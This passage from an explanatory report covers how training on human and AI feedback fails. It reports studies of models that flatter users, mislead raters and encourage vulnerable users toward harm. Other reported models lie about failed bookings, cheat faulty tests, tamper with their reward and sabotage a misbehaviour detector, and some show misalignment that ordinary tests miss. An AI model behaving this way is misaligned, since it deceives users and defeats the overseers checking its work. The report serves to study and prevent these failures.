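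Recent evidence on AI judges conflicts. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies with judges that either answered at once or reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the judges that answered at once produced policies with higher peak quality. With one reasoning judge, the policy's independent Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an untrained version of that judge had reached 542 by then, so which judge was better depended on when training stopped.

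*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a separate, stronger judge, with much of the gain coming after 700 to 1,000 steps. The two projects trained their judges differently, and each used another AI model as its standard of quality. In the work by Raychev and colleagues, that model also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the non-reasoning judges. The conflict is another reason to test a judge in a small training run before committing to it.

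### How much training the data can support

More preference data allows more training before the reward becomes unreliable, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\ln M$, the policy hasn't used all the information in the data. If it is much larger, the extra movement brings no reliable gain and risks overoptimisation.

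Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles $\ln M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, which supports about twice the divergence and about 41% more improvement. The formula very closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula gives the shape of the relationship but omits constants that vary between tasks, so the company can't use it to calculate exactly when to stop.

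### Stopping, asking again and continuing

A developer who stops training at the peak can update the reward and resume. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. For both tasks, a copy of the same model did the routine judging, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a scarce human expert.

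In the version that changed only the judge's instructions, the researchers trained the policy for 50 steps at a time, then had the expert score 100 new outputs. Training continued unless the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check. If it had, the researchers collected fresh expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, used it to write a better rubric for the judge, and started again.

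In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on the expert's written assessments. This judge was more robust, so they updated it at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for a decline.

The table shows each approach's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's own scores. That training raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but took up to roughly 100,000 expert judgements.

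| Judge used in training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped at the first decline | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, but most of the improvement came from the first rewrite. On research plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than the original judge. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks, and the expert's written comments were essential. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update. Judges trained only on the comments did as well as those trained on both comments and scores.

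These results are good evidence for returning to the experts during training instead of collecting all the labels at the start. They aren't conclusive, because the expert was an AI model, there were only two tasks, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Human experts may also disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself.

### A practical stopping procedure

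The company could use a similar procedure for its own agent:

1. Before training, set aside some customer messages that the policy will never train on, and choose supervisors whose judgements won't enter the reward.
2. Every 50 steps, save a copy of the policy and have it answer 100 of these messages. Supervisors score the replies without knowing which copy wrote them.
3. Score the same replies with the training judge and compare the trends.
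4. If the supervisors' scores fall clearly or repeatedly, stop and go back to the best saved copy.
5. Collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs, including those that the training judge overrated, and use them to update the reward.
6. Resume training, with new messages for the next checks. Judgements that have gone into the reward are no longer independent.

Going back to a saved copy matters because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened.

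One low score may be bad luck. If quality is constant and the checks vary randomly, the score falls between two checks half the time. The chance of two falls in a row is 1 in 6, and of three in a row 1 in 24. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after a fixed number of consecutive declines and keeping the best copy. In the paper's simulator, this caught 99% of the overoptimised runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised. Real training may be less predictable than the simulation, and waiting for a third decline takes another 50 steps, so a single large fall is also a good reason to stop.

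At this rate, 1,000 training steps would require 2,000 human judgements. To save money, the company could use a second AI judge for most checks and supervisors for every fourth one. Supervisors should still assess the final choice on unused messages, because the highest-scoring copy out of twenty is probably ahead partly by luck.

Other signs can prompt an earlier check:

| Sign | What the company should do |
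|---|---|
| Replies get longer but the independent score doesn't rise | Compare replies of similar length and correct any preference for padding |
| Replies repeat the same points or phrases | Read a sample and have people label the repetitive ones |
| The training judge's score pulls away from the independent score | Stop, return to the best copy and update the reward |
| Nearly every reply gets the top score | Add criteria that distinguish good replies from very good ones |

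Repetition may be a better warning than length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined 256 outputs from each saved copy of a model whose accuracy was declining. The amount of restatement correlated with accuracy on held-out questions at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. The randomness of the model's outputs, which developers often monitor, gave no warning. These results come from only one training run, and other failures may look different. In one of Ye and Benton's story-writing runs, quality collapsed around step 700 as the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

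One judge may be stricter than the other, so a gap between their scores isn't a problem in itself. The warning sign in the medical run from *Rubric Dropout* was that the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. If both judges make the same mistake, quality can fall while the gap stays constant, so two AI judges can't replace occasional checks by people.

A developer can also make the reward more conservative from the start. Liu and colleagues describe averaging several reward models, or subtracting a penalty when the reward is uncertain. Suppose several models give one reply an average score of 8 with a spread of 3, and another an average of 7 with a spread of 0.5. Subtracting the spread leaves 5 and 6.5, so training favours the second reply, on which the models agree more closely. This delays overoptimisation only where the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same supervisors,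 they may all overrate the same reply.

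## How training on human feedback goes wrong

Human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour even when every rater is careful. People reward what looks good to them, so an agent can sometimes get more reward by making its work look better than by doing it better. This problem starts with what people can see and what they like, and overoptimisation makes it worse.

### When agreement pays better than truth

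A customer mistakes a temporary hold on her statement for a second charge and complains to the company. The hold will disappear in a few days. The agent can either agree with her and apologise, or explain the hold.

Suppose that agreeing earns an average reward of 0.4, because some raters like an apology whoever is right. The explanation earns 1 if the rater recognises that it is correct and 0 if not. If raters recognise it with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

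$$\text{agree: } 0.4 \qquad \text{explain: } p$$

If raters recognise the correct answer less than 40% of the time, an agent gets more reward for agreeing than for telling the truth. This can happen even if no rater prefers a false answer.

Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help. If $p$ is 0.3, averaging their scores still gives 0.3. Taking the majority of five independent raters makes things worse, because at least three of them recognise the correct answer only 16% of the time. Showing raters the payment record would be more useful, because it raises $p$. So would telling them not to reward apologies for things that didn't happen, which lowers the 0.4.

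A good average can also hide the problem. Suppose raters recognise correct answers 90% of the time for refunds and 25% of the time for technical faults, and half the messages concern each. If agreeing with the customer earns 0.4 on either topic, an agent that always tells the truth earns more on average (0.575) than one that always agrees. But an agent that tells the truth about refunds and agrees with customers about faults earns 0.65.

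### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Training can encourage it if raters prefer replies that match the user's views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answers.

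To see whether human preferences were partly responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the results to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

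The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

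Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training probably contributed too.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so for three sets of human preferences, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

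| User's claim | Anthropic's crowd workers | Users of Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment, annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. They were voting on replies to their own messages, which may explain part of the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these preferences, so the table doesn't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

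### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

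A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose the main reward is 0.6 for an honest correction and 0.4 for flattery, while users' ratings average 0.3 for the correction and 0.9 for flattery.

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the correction | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.55 |

OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. But that trial relied on ratings and preferences much like those used in training, so it was likely to share their bias. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well. It started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

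OpenAI first published a shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

### How well remedies for sycophancy work

One simple remedy is to add a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the preference model scores. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the preference model selected less sycophantic replies. They also compared the preference model without that request to an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, each picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the preference model's choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of the ideal judge's. The ideal judge still chose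 some sycophantic replies because sometimes none of the replies were truthful.

Developers can also change the training examples. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models on synthetic examples of disagreeing with users' incorrect statements, which reduced sycophancy on new prompts without harming general performance. In 2026, researchers at Harvard proposed subtracting reward for unwarranted agreement instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the preference data so that agreement isn't rewarded most where users need correcting, but they haven't tested this.

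Newer models show that a developer can keep sycophancy low. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies with messages designed to provoke sycophancy, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Rates in ordinary conversations should be lower.

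### Errors that raters can't see

Raters can also reward a failure because they mistake it for a success. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong movement.

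*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens with language models. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The story model learned from a reward model trained either on general preferences from Chatbot Arena or on human judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

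The researchers then had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
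|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. When defending a wrong answer to a story question, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The model trained on programming wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

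### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result comes from an unrealistic set-up. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The policy saw extracts too short to answer about 86–88% of the questions, so it could learn to write persuasive arguments but not to find the right answers.

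A repeat of the training with general preferences used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could read whole stories. Both the policy and the reward model received the full story, and the policy was prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. Access to the full story made a large difference, since accuracy stayed close to chance with the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on the stories.

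Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was intentional, because real raters often can't check a long source either, but their paper hadn't mentioned this choice. Chandna and colleagues also found that the set-up cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the evaluation with people.

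The original study still shows that training can make wrong outputs more convincing to real people, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where raters and models usually have more information. The disagreement fits the 40% example well. A reward model that can't check an answer has a low $p$, so training favors persuasive answers, whereas a reward model that can read the story gives the AI a reason to be right.

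The most reliable remedy is to give raters what they need to check the work. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of human ratings, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. A method that examines a model's internal activity detected flawed programs almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance when the model had been trained on human feedback.

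Lang and Forré propose tracking what raters believe they saw. Suppose an agent says it has sent a refund, but the payment failed, and a supervisor approves the conversation because she believes the agent. If the company knows what she believed, it can interpret her approval as a reward for sending refunds, not for claiming to have sent them. The proposal is still theoretical, and it requires a good enough model of the rater's beliefs. In this example, it would be simpler to show the supervisor the payment result with the conversation.

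### Users who reward harmful replies

Training an agent on customers' ratings gives it an incentive to treat customers differently from one another. Customers reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so the agent can learn which kinds of people give high ratings to which replies. It has no information about most hired raters, so it can only learn tricks that work on them on average.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs. Some users were vulnerable and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, while others rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise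 them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly.

It makes sense that such a small group was enough. If harmful encouragement earns a reward of 1 from vulnerable users and 0 from others, the policy that earns the most reward treats the two groups differently whether vulnerable users make up 2% or 50% of all users. A smaller group only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

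In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated it poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A customer service agent could learn to do the same with refunds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

This kind of failure is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of customers receive harmful replies, a supervisor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The company would do better to test pairs of messages that make the same request but describe different customers.

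The remedies worked only partly:

- Mixing in safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which could make the model look safer than it was.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

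These experiments used only simulated users, so they show what training can produce but not how common those results are. The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from a real product that user ratings can contribute to harmful agreement, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model singled out vulnerable people.

More recent models adjust their agreement to what they know about a user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile instead made little difference. The experiment used invented users and doesn't show that training on ratings caused the effect. It still gives the company a reason to leave out the customer's profile when the agent is only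 checking whether a charge was correct.

### Loss of variety

Raters may prefer familiar wording, and training can turn a mild preference into near-uniform output. Suppose the agent has five equally good ways to answer a message and uses each 20% of the time. Raters choose the most familiar answer over any of the others 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy gives that answer with probability

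$$\frac{0.2\,e^{0.41/0.1}}{0.2\,e^{0.41/0.1} + 4 \times 0.2} \approx 94\%$$

The other four answers almost disappear, although each would beat the familiar one in 40% of comparisons. This loss of variety hardly matters for routine refunds, but it would matter if the company used the same model to suggest advertising ideas or simulate a range of customers. It can also slow later training, because group-relative updates get little signal from nearly identical replies.

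The evidence that raters' taste causes this is less direct than the evidence on sycophancy. Raters' preferences can clearly move a policy's style in one direction, as when Lee and colleagues' trained models wrote longer summaries, but longer summaries aren't necessarily more alike. Sharma and colleagues also note that the training algorithm affects how varied a model's outputs are, so a loss of variety doesn't prove that raters prefer familiar text. The company could check by asking raters to compare replies that have the same content but differ in how usual their wording is, and then measuring how varied the agent's replies are before and after training.

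Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would reduce the familiar answer's share from 94% to 36%, but it would also limit useful changes. A more precise remedy is to tell raters to record a tie when two replies differ only in wording. Ties don't train the reward model to score the familiar reply higher.

### What changes with an AI judge

Replacing people with an AI judge would solve some of these problems but not others.

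| Failure | Would an AI judge avoid it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Only if its rubric and training favour accuracy | Claude 2's preference model, which learned helpfulness from human choices, sometimes preferred sycophantic replies |
| Errors that raters can't see | It avoids time pressure, but not missing information | Training improved accuracy much more when the reward model could read the full story |
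| Manipulation of receptive users | It removes the direct reward for pleasing a user, but may miss subtle harm | GPT-4o-mini recognised open encouragement of harm better than subtle steering |
| Loss of variety | Probably not, since the judge has tastes too | Indirect: AI feedback also led to longer summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment |

An AI judge can also encourage sycophancy without copying it from human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is wrong about the facts.

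One experiment tested 20 qualities that seemed likely to make models agree inappropriately. For each quality, researchers wrote one rubric that favoured it and one that favoured its opposite, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at step 1,000.

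The effect is modest, and it went in both directions for 20 randomly chosen qualities. But all 20 of the selected pairs differed in the expected direction, so a well-meant rubric can push a model towards sycophancy. A company that asks its judge to reward supportive replies should also specify that supportive replies correct customers who are wrong.

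## How training on entity feedback goes wrong

Training generates thousands of outputs and reinforces the ones that score well. If an AI judge or an automatic test regularly makes even a small scoring mistake, the agent can learn to produce the outputs that the mistake rewards.

### Order, length and family resemblance

The best-known bias of AI judges is a preference for the answer in a particular position, either first or second. This bias has shrunk in the best models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices were from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from an even split. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away, choosing one position about 69% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of its five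 judges from 2026. Averaging over both orders removes most of the remaining bias.

Length bias has lasted longer. All five of those 2026 judges still favoured wordy answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the choices of twelve judges with human labels in several languages. On some criteria, all twelve chose the longer response more often than people did, though on one only five did.

Even a small length bias can matter in training. Suppose a judge scores four equally good replies 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 because the first two are longer. After a group-relative update divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the whole training signal for that message comes from length. The same bias would have had little effect if the replies had differed widely in quality. Replies may therefore start to get longer only once the policy is fairly good and its replies differ less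 in quality. Comparing replies of similar length is a safer remedy than a flat length penalty, which might teach the agent to leave out useful details, such as when a refund will arrive.

Judges also favour text from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and judged the answers. All eight favoured their own, even the two Qwen models, which came last overall with fewer than 1% of first places each. Answer quality, position and knowing which model wrote an answer didn't explain the bias.

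*PRIMEAPE* measures this bias by comparing each judge with both people and unrelated judges. Suppose a judge picks a related model's replies 60% of the time, people pick them 50% of the time, and unrelated judges pick them 53% of the time. The judge picks them ten points more often than people do, but three of those points are common to AI judges in general, which leaves seven points of self-preference. Measured this way, self-preference was positive for most pairs of related models and most criteria.

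If a judge gives higher scores to the replies most typical of its own writing, this bias affects training even when every candidate comes from the same policy, because only an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the probability that a judge assigned to each text as the reward. When the judge and the policy came from the same model, this reward had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the policy's own probability for the text, so training pushed the policy towards its most typical outputs. A judge that writes a verdict may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to watch for a loss of variety when a model judges itself.

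The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges can also favour particular model families. Using several judges helps less if they share a weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested whether emotional wording could change a verdict and found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. If a policy learns wording that sways one judge, the same wording may well sway the whole panel.

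### Passing the test without doing the job

Style doesn't affect a verifier's reward, but a verifier can check the wrong thing. Suppose the company's payment script checks for a refund only in the company's log. An agent that logs refunds without sending them gets the full reward. If the agent does this even once by chance, training starts to reinforce it.

Group-relative updates reinforce a successful cheat most strongly when the agent's other attempts fail. If one attempt in eight cheats successfully and the other seven fail, the average reward is 0.125 and the cheating attempt's advantage is 2.65. If four honest attempts also succeed, its advantage falls to 0.77. Agents therefore learn to cheat fastest on tasks that are too hard or have faulty tests.

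Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail them. The model's instructions included hints about weaknesses in the tests. In the runs where the model learned to exploit these weaknesses, almost every attempt did so by the end of training, which normally took 24 steps. Because of the hints, the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would find such weaknesses by itself.

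Judged by the reward alone, this looks like excellent progress. A company can detect some cheating if its evaluations include a few tasks with no honest solution, such as a request to refund an order that doesn't exist. If the script reports success, the agent has found a weakness in the script. The company should keep these tasks out of training, where the agent could earn reward on them only by cheating. The tasks reveal only the kinds of cheating they allow.

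The most direct remedy is to fix the tests. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the problems without the known weaknesses, and those models did not learn to cheat. But finding every weakness in advance is much harder in a large training run with many kinds of tasks.

### How cheating can spread

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. According to The Decoder's article on the study, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the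 safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already associates cheating with dishonesty and sabotage, so training that makes it more likely to cheat also makes it more likely to do the others.

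Ordinary RLHF afterwards only partly solved the problem. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on programming tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still cheats, but it is no longer learning to break a rule, so misbehaviour spreads much less to other tasks. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made misbehaviour spread more, probably because training then rewarded the model for disobeying them. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting when training Claude models, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

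Jose and Stastny independently replicated the main result, with five training runs in each condition. They tested the trained models with conversations designed to provoke misconduct and with two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat. Models trained with inoculation prompts also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on these tests as models that never did. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models it tested.

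The researchers then tried to teach the same lesson in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model began to speak favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how later training will change it.

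### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Some remedies may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate harmless conversations mixed with programs that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the models general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

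| Training data with security flaws | GPT-4o, normal questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, normal questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Nearly all these models would have passed a test with normal questions. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations had a similar effect. The models did well on standard tests but misbehaved when the question resembled the original training.

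Inoculation prompts had this weakness too. Prompts of a similar form could trigger misbehaviour later, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. These models learned by imitation, so the effect could be a different size in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported in October 2025 that it can be hard to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the benefit.

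Anthropic later ran a much larger test, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that it knew to be vulnerable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to get answers, and it was also willing to tamper with its own reward. To satisfy one grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the simulations.

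When there was no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotaging research, whereas the model in the 2025 study did sabotage it. The two models may have learned different lessons from cheating. The 2025 model seemed to acquire harmful goals, while Qi's model did harmful things mainly to score well.

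If an agent trained with a faulty payment script, problem-free chat answers are weak evidence that it won't cheat. The company should test the agent with its usual tools and a visible target, in a safe copy of the payment system where it could cheat.

### Traits that a judge passes on

When a judge passes on a visible mistake, such as treating swearing as abuse, supervisors can find it by reading the labels. But a judge might also pass on traits through labels that look unrelated to them.

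The idea comes from a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained to imitate the sequences sometimes became fond of cats too, although the sequences contained no mention of cats. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have since found it in some small open models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, so it may depend on how developers train the model.

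The 2025 experiment involved only imitation. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested preference labels. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. For each sequence, the researchers measured how much this instruction raised the judge's probability of writing it. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

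They trained the neutral model on these pairs with DPO and trained another copy with the labels reversed. The table shows how often each trained model was more likely than a control model to choose the target animal, across 50 versions of a multiple-choice question.

| Judge's favourite animal | Trained on the labels | Trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
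| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The labels clearly transmitted the preference for cats and lions, but the result for pandas was weak. These judges were also unusual because the researchers read their preferences from internal probabilities. When a judge with the same kind of instruction wrote out its choice between sequences, the effect did not appear in the expected direction. The effect was stronger in some tests when the judge itself had been trained on biased data.

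Kim and Choi showed that scores alone can carry a trait in reinforcement learning. Their account explains why this depends on both models. For a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the change in a preference $B$ is roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$, and $k_i$ is how much that output's probability rises when the learner moves towards the preference. In this invented example, two judges have the same favourite animal but favour different outputs:

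| Output | $k_i$ | Advantage from the learner's own model as judge | Advantage from another model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | 0.1 | +1 | −1 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fourth | −0.1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of $A_i k_i$ | | 0.4 | 0 |

The first judge's scores push the learner towards the animal, and the second judge's don't.

Kim and Choi trained two small models, of one to two billion parameters, on invented words or numbers. They compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal. After allowing for chance findings, they found that the learner acquired the judge's preference in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of text and animals. When they removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested.

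The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. The animals the models named changed in only two combinations. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers also influenced how a learner described itself, but the choices implied by its probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. As in the work by Magistrali and colleagues, the reward came from a judge's probabilities instead of a written rating.

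Using an unrelated judge should reduce this risk, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family or with larger judges. But it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately chooses data to teach a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how to select preference pairs that look unrelated to a trait but still teach it, even to different kinds of model. Reading the pairs won't reveal this, but the company could train small copies of its agent with two different judges and compare their answers on traits it cares about, such as rudeness. It can only test for traits it thinks of.

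### A model that labels its own training data

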